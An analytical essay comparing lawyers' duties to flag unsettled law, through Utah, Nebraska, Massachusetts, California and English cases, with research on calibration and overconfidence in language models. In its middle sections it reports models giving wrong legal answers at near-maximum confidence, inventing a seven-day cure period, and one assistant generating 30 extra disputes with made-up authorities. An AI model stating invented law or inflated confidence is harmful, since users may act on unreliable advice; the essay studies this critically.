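# How lawyers and judges state uncertainty, and what it suggests for language models that sound too sure

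## Calibration, hedging and unsettled law

Large language models often state a doubtful answer in the same firm tone as a certain one. Lawyers face a similar problem whenever they advise a client or address a court, and their profession has long had rules for it. Some govern when a lawyer must tell a client that the law is unclear. Others define the confidence words used in written opinions, or require a lawyer to tell a judge about decisions that hurt the client's case. Researchers study the problem in language models by measuring how often a model is right when it expresses a given degree of confidence.

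Suppose a woman in Utah is divorcing her husband, whose employer granted him stock options during the marriage. These are rights to buy company shares at a fixed price. His are unvested, so he cannot use them for another few years and loses them if he quits first. She asks a lawyer or a chatbot whether the options are marital property, which the divorce court divides between the spouses, or belong to him alone. Donovan and Quam (2021), in *Unsettled Issue in a Divorce Suit*, an article for Utah lawyers, found no reported Utah case that directly answered this question. In Nebraska, a wife's dispute over the same point led to a malpractice case against her law firm, *Wood v. McGrath, North, Mullin & Kratz*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided in 1999.

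### Three reasons for doubt

The law would be settled if the couple lived in Indiana. An Indiana appeals court held in 1995 that options an employee would forfeit on leaving the job are not marital property, and it reaffirmed the rule in 2017, as *Unsettled Issue in a Divorce Suit* recounts. In Maryland, the Court of Special Appeals held in *Theresa Otley v. Christopher R. Otley* that unvested options can be marital property. The Arizona Court of Appeals treats them like pensions, which spouses there share to the extent that they were earned during the marriage. Someone who is unsure about the rule in Indiana or Maryland doesn't know settled law, and could resolve the doubt with a little research.

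Research does not remove the uncertainty in Utah. Under binding precedent, when a higher court decides a point of law, the lower courts of the same state must follow the decision whether or not they agree with it. Rulings from other states are not binding, though a judge may find them persuasive, so a lawyer could read every case from Indiana and Maryland and still not know what a Utah court would do. Binding precedent is a feature of common-law systems such as the American one. Civil-law countries work mainly from legal codes and, as *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) notes, put less weight on earlier rulings.

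Law is unsettled when no binding authority answers a legal question, or when authorities conflict, so that competent lawyers can disagree. The Nebraska Supreme Court uses nearly the same test. It considers a point unsettled when its own decisions have not resolved it and well-informed lawyers may reasonably doubt the answer. The requirement of reasonable doubt matters because an answer may be obvious even if no court has ruled on the point.

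It is not obvious whether Utah law treats unvested stock options as marital property. *Unsettled Issue in a Divorce Suit* sets out the material on each side. In 1982 the Utah Supreme Court treated a husband's pension as divisible even though he had to work another fifteen years to collect it, because he had earned part of the right while married. Ten years later the state's Court of Appeals let a professional basketball player keep the future payments under a contract he had signed during his marriage, since he would earn them by playing after it ended. An unvested option resembles both. The Utah Court of Appeals did not resolve the question in *Merrill v. Merrill* (2024). A trial judge had counted a husband's unvested stock as marital property, and the husband argued on appeal that only vested stock should count. The court rejected his argument because he cited no authority for it. After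 that decision, a Utah lawyer could tell the wife that one such award had survived an appeal, which gives her some support, but not that Utah had a rule. The lawyer might put her chances at, say, 60%.

Doubt can also come from missing facts, as a Nebraska case shows. In *Davidson v. Davidson* (1998), the Nebraska Supreme Court noted that it had never addressed unvested options, called other states' approaches "instructive", and held that such options are marital property to the extent that the spouses earned them during the marriage. That settled the law for Nebraska, but how many of a particular couple's options are marital property still depends on why the employer granted them and on several dates.

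Suppose the employer granted 1,000 options one year before the divorce, vesting four years after the grant. If the grant was an incentive for future work, the court's standard formula divides the time from grant to divorce by the time from grant to vesting, so a quarter of the options, or 250, are marital. If it was a reward for past work, and the husband joined the company after the wedding, all 1,000 are marital. If it was half for each purpose, as the court read the options in *Davidson*, 625 are marital. The lawyer can narrow that range by questioning the client, but not by doing more legal research. Donovan and Quam list the useful questions: whether a letter explained the grant, whether it followed the end of a big project, and whether colleagues of similar standing received the same.

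A chatbot may lack a more basic fact: which jurisdiction the user means. It has to work this out before it can apply any law. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that this inference depends on the language of the conversation and can fail even when the answer is fluent and plausible. A Utah user who forgets to name the state could get a clear, confident account of Indiana's rule.

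Machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes reducible uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and irreducible uncertainty, which comes from a question with several valid answers or too little context. It suggests looking things up or training the model further for the first kind, and abstention, or declining to answer, for the second. The first remedy suits the Indiana case well, but abstention seems wrong for law. Unsettled law and missing facts both count as irreducible under this division, yet a lawyer who declined to answer in either case would be little use to the client. The lawyer can ask for missing facts, or say that the law is unsettled and explain which side the arguments favor.

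### Measuring whether confidence is deserved

A hedge is wording that makes a statement less confident, such as "probably" or "it is arguable that". The usual standard for judging whether someone hedges too much or too little is calibration, which is how closely their stated confidence matches how often they are right. When a calibrated speaker says they are 80% sure of each of their answers, about 80% of those answers are correct.

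If a speaker gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are correct, the calibration gap is 20 percentage points. This is false confidence, which means stating an answer more firmly than one's evidence or track record supports. It can be detected only over many answers, because a lawyer who is 90% confident of winning and loses may just have had one of the one in ten such cases that a well-calibrated lawyer would lose.

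A common way to turn such a record into one number comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to report anything except what they believed. In its modern form the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the answers, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. (Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for both possible outcomes, so its yes-or-no scores are twice as large as the ones here.)

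For the 100 answers at 90%, each correct answer scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and each wrong answer scores (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81. The 70 correct answers and 30 wrong ones add up to 25, so the average is 0.25. If the speaker had given the same answers at 70%, each correct one would have scored 0.09 and each wrong one 0.49, for a total of 21 and an average of 0.21.

The difference, 0.04, is the square of the 20-point gap, and this is no accident. If someone states the same probability p every time and is right a fraction a of the time, the score is

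(p − a)² + a(1 − a).

The speaker's choice of p affects only the first term, which is zero when p equals a, so overstating or understating confidence worsens the score. Brier remarked that a forecaster who expects to beat the system using only zeros and ones is "fooling nobody but himself". Models can also be trained to optimize formulas with this property.

Calibration differs from accuracy. The speaker who claimed 90% confidence and the speaker who claimed 70% gave identical answers and each got 70 right, so they were equally accurate and differed only in how confident they said they were.

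Calibrated answers can also be uninformative. Someone who says 50% to every question in an evenly split set of yes-or-no questions is perfectly calibrated, but their answers don't help anyone judge which outcome is more likely. A lawyer who calls every point of law arguable is unhelpful in the same way. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated the constant 50% answer on 100,000 questions. It had a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.25, and it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

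An informative speaker gives higher confidence to the answers that are more likely to be correct. Suppose the speaker with 70 correct answers out of 100 had given fifty of them at 90%, with 45 correct, and the other fifty at 50%, with 25 correct. Calibration is again perfect, but the Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.17, and the listener now knows which fifty answers to check. Statisticians call this kind of sorting "resolution". Kolassa shows in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that the score equals the penalty for miscalibration, minus the credit for resolution, plus a term for how hard the questions are, which the speaker cannot change. The speaker who said 90% throughout had a penalty of 0.04 and no credit, while the one who sorted the answers had a credit of 0.04 and no penalty.

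Real models can also have reasonable resolution but poor calibration. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol sets of experimental results and asked how likely a biological hypothesis was to be true. Each model gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about three-quarters of the time. But neither model's Brier score was significantly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, largely because the probabilities they stated were too low.

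*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports nearly the reverse. It compared the confidence a model states in words with one signal taken from its behaviour and another from its internal workings. All three had average calibration errors of about 4 percentage points, with no reliable difference between them, but the behavioural signal had more than twice the resolution of the stated confidence. The pooled comparison used somewhat different questions for each signal, so the calibration errors are only roughly comparable. Still, a model's stated confidence can have a low calibration error without telling users much about which answers to trust.

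Two difficulties remain when the answers are legal. First, calibration measures don't account for why a speaker is unsure. A lawyer's 60% for the Utah wife might reflect a failure to look up the cases, the absence of any ruling, or ignorance of when her husband's options vest, and each calls for a different next step. Second, a score needs an outcome. An answer on a settled point can be checked against the cases, but an answer on an unsettled point can't be checked until a court rules, so the probability has to be read as a forecast of what judges will do. Many such points never reach a judge because the parties settle out of court.

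### Adviser, advocate and judge

How firmly lawyers and judges should speak depends on their role. The preamble to the lawyers' conduct rules in the Missouri Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Rules* (1994) distinguishes two roles that the same lawyer may fill. As adviser, a lawyer gives the client "an informed understanding" of the client's rights and obligations and explains what they mean in practice. As advocate, the lawyer argues the client's side "zealously" within the rules of the adversary system.

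The adviser helps the client make decisions, such as whether to accept a settlement that leaves out the options. If the advice is bad, the client may sue for malpractice, and the authorities that regulate lawyers may discipline the adviser. Calibration is central to the adviser's job because a client who is told the chance of winning is 90% when it is really 60% may turn down a good offer.

Advocates speak to win, so the wife's advocate sounds sure that the options are marital property, and the husband's sounds sure that they are not. If a listener took each of them to be claiming 100% certainty, the pair would be right half the time and have a Brier score of 0.5, twice as bad as if each had claimed 50%. Nobody scores advocates this way, because judges know that a firm tone is part of the role. An advocate also has a duty to the court, as what Missouri's preamble calls "an officer of the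 legal system", and that duty limits what the advocate can excuse as zeal for the client.

A judge has to decide the case even when the law is unsettled. Judges answer mainly to higher courts, which can review their written decisions. In *Patrick M. Hogan v. Amanda H. Wong*, decided by the Rhode Island Supreme Court in July 2026, a magistrate had written 69 pages on a couple's divorce and awarded the wife, who worked at Moderna, all of her unvested options and stock units. A family-court judge upheld the decision, and so did the Supreme Court. The justices asked whether the magistrate had abused his discretion, which is an easier test to pass than whether they would have divided the property the same way. They set no general rule for unvested options.

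A state's highest court has the final say on state law. When the Nebraska Supreme Court wrote in *Davidson* that unvested stock options earned during a marriage are marital property, it made that statement correct for Nebraska rather than predicting what the law would be. A Nebraska adviser who had called the point doubtful a week earlier would not have been mistaken.

A chatbot user with the Utah wife's question is in the position of a client and needs advice that includes how likely she is to lose. An answer written like an advocate's brief or a judge's ruling could be just as fluent and cite the same cases but leave that out.

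## How overconfident language model answers are

Companies that release language models seldom say how well calibrated they are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense read the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gave a calibration score. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, a much older model, did cover calibration. The nine were examples rather than a full survey, so there may be exceptions. There is better evidence on whether the models of autumn 2026 decline to answer when they would otherwise be wrong.

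### Answering and abstaining

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from the AI comparison company Artificial Analysis, measures factual recall in six fields, including law. A model's score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower the score.

The test also produces a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not correct, which include partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% means that when a model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one half the time. The share of wrong answers among all its answers is usually much lower.

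In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its newer Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It was 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The published scores allow a rough count per 100 questions for three of these models, and for Claude Fable 5.1, which had the most right answers of any model:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined |
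|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |

Excluding partial answers, Carbon was wrong about 7% of the time when it gave an answer. Fable 5.1 was wrong about 24% of the time, even though it got more questions right.

These wrong answers don't prove miscalibration. If a model has probability p of being right, answering gains it p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, which is positive whenever p is above 50%. To get the best score, a perfectly calibrated model should answer every question it is more likely to get right than wrong, even if it is only 55% sure. But a 55% answer and a 99% answer may look the same to the reader. If a wrong answer lost three points instead of one, the break-even point would be 75%, and the same model should decline more often.

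Two models can also get almost the same score with very different accuracy and hallucination rates. On an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon a score of 42 and GPT-6 Astra 43. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly and Argon only 50%, but Astra's hallucination rate was 51% and Argon's was 15%. Either model would suit a quiz contestant, but a client who will turn down a settlement because of the answer should probably prefer Argon. Anthropic describes a similar trade-off between two of its models. Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score.

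Rates from different tests shouldn't be compared. Fortune (2026) checked archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that the stated hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% about three hours later. Neither figure is comparable with the 50% above, because the 50% calculation leaves out every question the model got right.

### Confidence on easy and hard questions

A model can only answer or abstain, so to find out whether it is right 90% of the time when it is 90% sure, a tester has to ask it for a number. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all much less capable than the models in the table above. The questions came from six sets: true-or-false trivia, science trivia, reading passages, logic puzzles, ready-made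 answers of which about half were false, and guesses at how long a person will live. On average the models said they were 88% sure and were right 79% of the time.

That nine-point gap is an average of very different results. On the reading passages, o3 was right 98% of the time, but its stated confidence was 76%. On the logic puzzles, which come from the American law-school admission test but involve no law, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time with a stated confidence of 86%. Psychologists have long known that people also tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern they call the hard-easy effect. Which questions are hard depends on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97% of the same logic puzzles right, with a stated confidence of 98%.

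Reading passages and logic puzzles differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that varies the difficulty but keeps the same type of question. Each prompt gives an American's sex and an age the person has already reached, and the model has to guess the person's age at death. The model also gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability for any guess comes from official life tables. The models overestimated their chance of getting within one year, which is hard, giving 34.2% when the real chance was 9.6%. They underestimated their chance of getting within 20 years, which is much easier, giving 80.5% when the real chance was 92.0%.

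Between the hardest and the easiest version, the real chance of being right rose by 82 points, but stated confidence rose by only 46. The simplest explanation is that stated confidence is a noisy reading of the real chance, so it tends to land nearer the middle. It would then be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, even for a speaker who isn't overconfident in general.

Average overconfidence therefore depends on how many hard questions the tester includes, so no single figure describes language models in general. Subtracting the same amount from every stated probability would not fix the problem either. Subtracting nine points would help GPT-4o a little on the logic puzzles but make o3 worse on the reading passages. Some newer models have also stated probabilities that were too low, as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol did when Igoe and colleagues asked them about biological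 hypotheses.

The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, matched their confidence to their accuracy much better on LifeEval. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their real chance of being right was 54.2%, against 66.5% and 52.8% for the ordinary chat models. Some of this improvement may come from remembering the life tables, which are public. The researchers had another model screen the answers, and it found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found almost none in those from Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose average confidence was still within two percentage points of its real chance of being right. The hard-easy effect also persisted in the answers that showed no sign of the tables.

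In the study's tests with ready-made answers, the prompt presented each answer as the model's own earlier one. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96% confidence in these answers, of which 52% were right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user, so the prompt may have inflated the result. The researchers also had no rule for scoring replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure" and dropped them. There were only 54, but lawyers mostly hedge in words, and this study can't show whether models express uncertainty more accurately in words than in numbers.

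As with unsettled law, research can't remove the doubt from LifeEval's questions, because nobody can reliably guess a stranger's age at death to within a year. But actuaries have tables of the real chances, and no such table exists for rulings by Utah divorce courts.

### Sixty cases in Indian contract law

In early 2026, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave 60 short contract disputes to three consumer products: ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, the Meta AI assistant inside WhatsApp, and the free version of Perplexity, which searches the web before it answers. They built the disputes from the facts of established cases and removed names, dates and places so that a system couldn't simply match a famous case to its summary. Each system had to give a verdict, the statute behind it and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

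Fifty of the disputes tested long-established doctrine, such as whether silence can amount to accepting an offer. The other ten mostly tested the Specific Relief (Amendment) Act of 2018, which changed the rules on specific performance, a court order that makes someone carry out a contract instead of paying damages for breaking it. Indian judges used to have discretion over whether to order it, but now they normally must, subject to exceptions in the statute.

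| System | Right, of all 60 | Right, of the last 10 | Average confidence | Wrong at confidence 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53 | 7 | 9.4 | 4 (6.7%) |
| Perplexity | 46 | 6 | 8.8 | 9 (15.0%) |
| Meta AI | 41 | 5 | 9.1 | 19 (31.7%) |

The percentages in the last column are shares of all 60 cases, so Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with near-maximum confidence in almost a third of them. All 19 of its errors came with a score of 9 or 10, so a user who double-checked only the answers with scores below 9 would have caught none of them. ChatGPT gave a score of 9 or 10 to four of its seven wrong verdicts, and Perplexity to nine of its fourteen.

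This measure combines how often a system is wrong with how often it gives near-certain answers. A system that always rated its confidence 10 would get a figure equal to its error rate. So John and colleagues don't present it as a measure of calibration, which would require knowing how many of the correct verdicts were also rated 9 or 10. Given the averages, most of the correct verdicts probably were.

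They suggest that the models made these errors because decades of judgments from before the amendment outweigh the newer statute in their output. They call this "precedent overfitting" and say that their design can't establish it as the cause. The results support it only weakly. Each system did worst on the last ten cases, but it got only one more wrong than on the ten before, which concerned damages and contract terms. Most of the errors were on the fifty disputes about established doctrine, including 14 of Meta AI's 19 and 10 of Perplexity's 14. The study is better evidence that these products made confident mistakes about law in general than that recent amendments caused the mistakes.

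In Case 54, one of the last ten, Perplexity made a mistake that anyone with the statute could catch. A seller breaks a contract, and the buyer at once hires someone else to complete the transaction and sues the seller for the cost. The amended Act allows this only after at least 30 days' written notice, which the buyer didn't give, so the claim fails. Perplexity made up a seven-day "cure period" that appears nowhere in the Act.

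Case 51 is about whether the 2018 amendment applies to contracts signed before it. The Supreme Court of India held in 2022, in *Katta Sujatha Reddy v. Siddamsetty Infra Projects*, that it does not. In late 2024 the court reviewed that judgment and recalled (withdrew) it. John and colleagues treat the question as unsettled since then, with no statute or ruling that clearly answers it. A lawyer advising a client with an older contract would need to mention both the 2022 ruling and its recall, because many articles and lower-court decisions may still rely on the ruling.

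The marking scheme for Case 51 therefore rewarded systems for expressing doubt. They had to recognise the current state of the law, and they lost credit if they presented the 2022 ruling as an unqualified rule. Meta AI treated the question as settled, missed the ruling's recall and rated its own answer 10 out of 10. John and colleagues don't describe how ChatGPT and Perplexity answered.

Two different failures could produce an answer like Meta AI's. A system might lack the information that the court recalled its judgment, which a search could supply. Or it might have that information and still fail to infer that the recall left the question open. Meta AI lacked the information, so its answer is little evidence of whether it could have made the inference.

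The prompt also discouraged doubt. It told each system to act as a senior jurist "equivalent to a Justice of the Supreme Court of India" and to deliver "a definitive verdict". Case 51 in effect asked for a judge's ruling and then marked it as an adviser's opinion. This doesn't fully excuse the confidence score of 10, because a judge can rule firmly while privately putting the chance of being right at 60%, and the score could have reflected that kind of doubt. But John and colleagues accept that the prompt may have raised confidence, and a user who asked the same question without those instructions might have got a more careful reply.

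The scores are hard to interpret. Nobody told the systems that a score of 9 should mean a 90% chance of being right. After the last case, Meta AI went on to invent 30 more disputes, each with a verdict, a made-up legal authority and a high confidence score. This suggests that its scores were at least partly there to fill in the format.

The sample is also small. If the 60 cases were a random draw from a larger pool, Meta AI's rate of confident errors in that pool could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 44%, and ChatGPT's from about 3% to 16%. Meta AI probably makes confident errors more often than ChatGPT on questions of this kind. The last ten cases are too few to support any ranking.

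### Recognising that law is unsettled

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl and colleagues, 2024) documented confident errors by language models about settled law. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it for made-up citations and court decisions that models presented with complete confidence. Developers have since replaced those models several times, but law students still encounter the problem. John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students, of whom 42% said an AI system had given them fake case citations on several occasions and another 37% said this had happened occasionally. The students were volunteers, not a random sample, and some of the fake citations may have come from older models.

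There is far less evidence on whether a model can tell that a legal question is open. Case 51 is a single question with only one system's answer on record. In a larger test of a similar ability in medicine, *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) replaced the right option in 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time, and GPT-4o 38%. The rest of the time, both models picked one of the three wrong answers.

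GPT-5 looks better if one considers its stated confidence as well as its choices. When the right option was present, it was right 83% of the time with an average confidence of 81%, which is slightly underconfident. When the right option was removed, its average confidence fell to 69%. GPT-5 abstained less often than GPT-4o, but it gave a wrong answer with confidence above 80% on 19% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. A client would get some benefit from seeing the lower confidence, but chatbots don't normally display it unless the user asks.

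In another part of the study, Tahermazandarani and colleagues kept the correct option and added a warning that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis. Average confidence fell only from 81% to 80% for GPT-5 and from 91% to 90% for GPT-4o. They count this as a failure to account for uncertainty. It seems at least as reasonable to call it correct behaviour, because the questions were as answerable as before and the models' accuracy hardly changed. A model that lowered its confidence whenever a prompt mentioned doubt would be responding to the wording rather than the evidence.

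The removed-answer test is also an imperfect stand-in for unsettled law. Each question still included all the facts and lacked only the right option, so a good doctor would have wanted to write "none of these" and might have found "insufficient information" a strange choice. In the Utah divorce, both possible answers are on the list, and respectable arguments support each. Recognising this requires judging the state of the legal authorities, which a medical exam question doesn't call for.

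A fair test for law would need both unsettled questions and similar settled ones, such as whether unvested stock options are marital property in Utah and in Indiana. Without the settled questions, a model could get a perfect score by calling everything unsettled. Lawyers would also have to agree on which questions were unsettled on a given date, because a court can settle a question, as Nebraska's did in *Davidson*, or reopen one, as India's did when it recalled its 2022 judgment.

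## The duty to tell a client that the law is unsettled

A lawyer who knows a legal question is open still has to decide what to tell the client. Most clients want a prediction, and some predictions will be wrong, but courts seldom hold that against the lawyer. Under a rule American judges call judgmental immunity, a lawyer who takes a reasonable, researched view of unsettled law is not liable if a court later takes the opposite view. Courts disagree more about whether a lawyer is liable for having a reasonable view but letting the client think it was certain.

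### Being wrong and hiding doubt

In 1975 Ralph Williams, a trust company executive, asked his cousin, a partner in the Boston law firm Gaston Snow, about two family trusts from which he and his brother and sister might one day inherit. He wanted to know whether he could give up his share without owing federal gift tax. After its tax partners approved a memorandum on the question, the firm wrote to him that giving up his share "gives rise to no Federal gift tax liability". His brother and sister relied on the same advice and gave up their shares a year later.

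Someone who turns down an inheritance within a reasonable time hasn't made a taxable gift to whoever gets it instead. The law was unsettled on whether that time began when the person learned of the possible inheritance, which for the Williams family was long before 1975, or only when the right to it became definite. The US Tax Court chose the earlier date in 1961 and again in 1972. A federal appeals court reversed the second ruling in 1973, but its decision was binding only in its region, and the tax authorities hadn't said they accepted it. In 1982 the US Supreme Court chose the earlier date by six votes to three, and the siblings had to pay gift tax with interest.

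The siblings sued the firm's partners. In *Williams v. Ely* (1996), Justice Wilkins, writing for the highest court in Massachusetts, accepted that the firm's answer had been a reasonable view of the law in 1975. But he faulted "the apparent certainty of the opinion given", which denied the siblings a chance to assess the risk and consider alternatives. He upheld the trial judge's finding that competent lawyers in the field would have mentioned the risk.

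Ralph and his brother knew that the firm didn't guarantee its opinions, but Wilkins held that this didn't excuse the firm. Any client knows that lawyers can be wrong, but these clients needed to know that courts had disagreed about this point. A chatbot's standing notice that it can make mistakes would be a weak defence for the same reason.

If the firm had warned the siblings, they could have kept their shares, which the trial judge found they would have done. Or they could have given up the shares and filed gift tax returns, which would have started a three-year limit on any claim by the tax authorities. If they had filed in 1976 or 1977, that limit would probably have expired before the Supreme Court ruled, and other beneficiaries did avoid the tax because the time limit had passed. So a warning would have been useful even to a client who agreed with the firm's reading of the law and wanted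 to go ahead.

Massachusetts judges still apply this duty, including to settlements. Mass. Lawyers Weekly's *Attorneys* (2019) reports an appeal by a client who had settled for $200,000 after a severe brain injury at an offshore light tower. The appeals court revived his malpractice claim and said the claim required an understanding of a lawyer's duty to advise properly when the law is unsettled.

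Beverly Wood's divorce in Nebraska raised the same stock-option question as the Utah wife's, and she settled before the state's courts had answered it. The settlement left out her husband's unvested options and reduced the value of the marital property by about $210,000 for possible tax on the couple's shares. Nebraska law was unsettled on both points. Wood testified that her lawyer, Timothy Pugh, told her she was getting 40% of the marital property and that a judge might award her between 35% and 50%. She said he didn't mention either point and that she wouldn't have signed if he had.

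Pugh's range of "35 to 50 percent" expressed uncertainty and may have been well calibrated. But a percentage of the marital property means little to a client who doesn't know that the definition of marital property is in dispute. Knowing only the range, Wood couldn't have asked about the options or bargained over them.

The trial judge ruled for Pugh's firm on these points, and an appeals court agreed because it thought judgmental immunity covered a lawyer's silence as well as predictions. The Nebraska Supreme Court reversed. Justice Connolly (1999), in *Wood v. McGrath, North, Mullin & Kratz*, reasoned that the immunity exists because nobody can reliably predict how courts will resolve unsettled law, and telling a client that a point is unsettled takes no prediction. Immunity for silence would also let a lawyer stop researching once it was clear that no Nebraska court had ruled. And in a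 settlement "it is the client, not the attorney, who bears the risk", so the client should decide whether to accept it.

The last argument is the most important, and invented figures for the Utah wife illustrate it. Suppose her share of the options would be worth $100,000, her husband offers $50,000 if she drops the claim, and a trial would cost her $15,000. With a 60% chance of winning, the trial is worth $45,000 to her on average, slightly less than the offer. Her lawyer can supply the 60% and the $15,000. Only she knows whether she could cope with ending up $15,000 poorer, or whether she would regret the settlement for years. If the lawyer just tells her the options belong to her husband, she may accept much less than $50,000. If he tells her they are marital property, she may turn the offer down without realising she is gambling.

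Connolly didn't find Pugh negligent. The case went back for a new trial on whether he had shown the skill and diligence of an ordinary lawyer. A failure to warn isn't automatically malpractice elsewhere either. In the Vermont Supreme Court case *Roberts v. Chimileski*, property developers argued for such a rule and lost. Their lawyers had failed to disclose the risk of a plan in an unsettled area of permit law.

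### The case against a duty to warn

The California Court of Appeal had taken the opposite view in 1981. Stella Davis was getting divorced in 1970 when she asked her lawyer, Frank Damrell, whether she had any claim to her husband's Army pension. Damrell, a former judge who had followed pension law closely for years, told her she had none. Four years later, the state's highest court held that spouses must share such pensions equally. Davis sued, arguing that Damrell should have told her the point was unsettled so that she could choose whether to fight for a share.

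Presiding Justice Racanelli (1981), in *Davis v. Damrell*, agreed that the law had been unsettled in 1970 but found that the lawyer had no duty to tell the client so. He wrote that a lawyer need not mention every alternative "no matter how remote or tenuous", and that requiring a warning would "render the exercise of such professional judgment meaningless". A client hires a lawyer to work out an answer from conflicting rulings, and may be no better off if the lawyer has to leave the conflict for the client to resolve.

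Racanelli also thought that a duty to warn would defeat the purpose of the immunity, and this seems to me the more serious worry about the rule in *Wood*.

Any client whose lawyer guesses wrong can claim the lawyer should have warned them. Once a court adopts the contrary view, that view also looks more obvious than it did before. Lawyers who expect such claims may protect themselves by warning about everything.

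The immunity in *Davis* applied only if the lawyer had done the research. Racanelli relied heavily on Damrell's long study of the subject, and the California Supreme Court later explained the result the same way in *Aloy v. Mash*. This requirement answers one of Connolly's objections, since a California lawyer can't stop reading after finding that a question is open.

The rest of the argument is weaker. Davis's claim to the pension was neither remote nor tenuous, because Racanelli himself found that reasonable lawyers could differ about it. A warning also doesn't make the lawyer's judgment meaningless. Damrell could have told Davis that he thought she would lose but that no California court had settled the point. She would then have had his opinion and a way to decide how far to rely on it.

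The research condition also does little to help the listener, who can't see the research. A language model would satisfy *Davis* if it found every relevant Utah ruling, weighed them sensibly and then presented its best guess as established law. Its answer would look the same to the user as one about Indiana, where the point is settled.

In *Crosby v. Jones* (1998), the Florida Supreme Court quoted Racanelli's reasoning with approval, but the facts were much more favorable to the lawyer. Patricia Jones had been in a collision with a newspaper company's employee. Her lawyer, Samuel Crosby, settled with the driver and the car's owner and agreed to permanently dismiss the claims against them, while trying to preserve the claim against the newspaper. An appeals court then held that the dismissal had ended that claim too.

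When Crosby agreed to the dismissal, he had the support of a Florida statute, a Florida Supreme Court decision more than ten years old, and two rulings from his own appellate district. One ruling from another district conflicted with these, but the authorities it cited didn't support it. The Florida Supreme Court held that he had no duty "under these circumstances" to tell Jones about the conflict, and that lawyers shouldn't have to take direction from clients on intricate points of law.

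Connolly's explanation is that *Crosby* concerned law that appeared settled, whereas Pugh had no Nebraska ruling in his favour. This seems right, and it means the two courts disagree less than the quotation from *Davis* suggests. The Florida court added that lawyers may sometimes have to disclose a conflict. It mentioned an earlier Florida case in which a lawyer had to warn the client because the question was already pending before the state's highest court.

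Crosby's reading of the law was also correct, but that didn't protect Jones from a court that got the law wrong. The Florida Supreme Court disapproved the ruling against her in 1994, but it had declined to review her case two years earlier, so she had already lost her claim against the newspaper.

### Significant risk

English judges have gone further and held that a lawyer can be right about the law and still negligent for not warning the client. The leading case is *Barker v Baxendale Walker*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2017. Iain Barker had co-founded a business worth £30–40 million and wanted to reduce the tax on selling his shares. In 1998 Baxendale Walker, a firm of specialist tax solicitors, advised him to put them into a trust for the company's employees and their families. He paid about £2.5 million for this advice, according to *To warn or not to warn* by Farrer & Co,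 the solicitors who acted for him in the appeal.

The tax exemption behind the scheme did not apply if the trust could benefit people with a stake in the company or anyone connected with them. The trust excluded Barker, but it excluded his family only until he died. Baxendale Walker reasoned that after Barker's death his relatives would no longer be connected with anyone who had a stake. HMRC, the British tax authority, disagreed, and Barker eventually settled for £11.3 million in tax and interest, then sued the solicitors.

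The trial judge, Mr Justice Roth, thought the solicitors' reading was correct. He still found them negligent for not giving Barker a general health warning that HMRC might challenge any tax avoidance scheme and that he might have to defend this one in court. But Barker would have gone ahead anyway, so the lack of that warning caused him no loss. A specific warning that the clause about his family might defeat the exemption would have stopped him, but Roth held that the solicitors didn't have to give one, because their reading was probably right and the arguments weren't finely balanced.

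The general warning is true of every avoidance scheme, whereas the specific one would have shown Barker where his scheme was weak and that he could fix it by permanently excluding his family. In this case, that difference decided who paid for the loss. Whether readers in general ignore broad disclaimers is a separate, empirical question.

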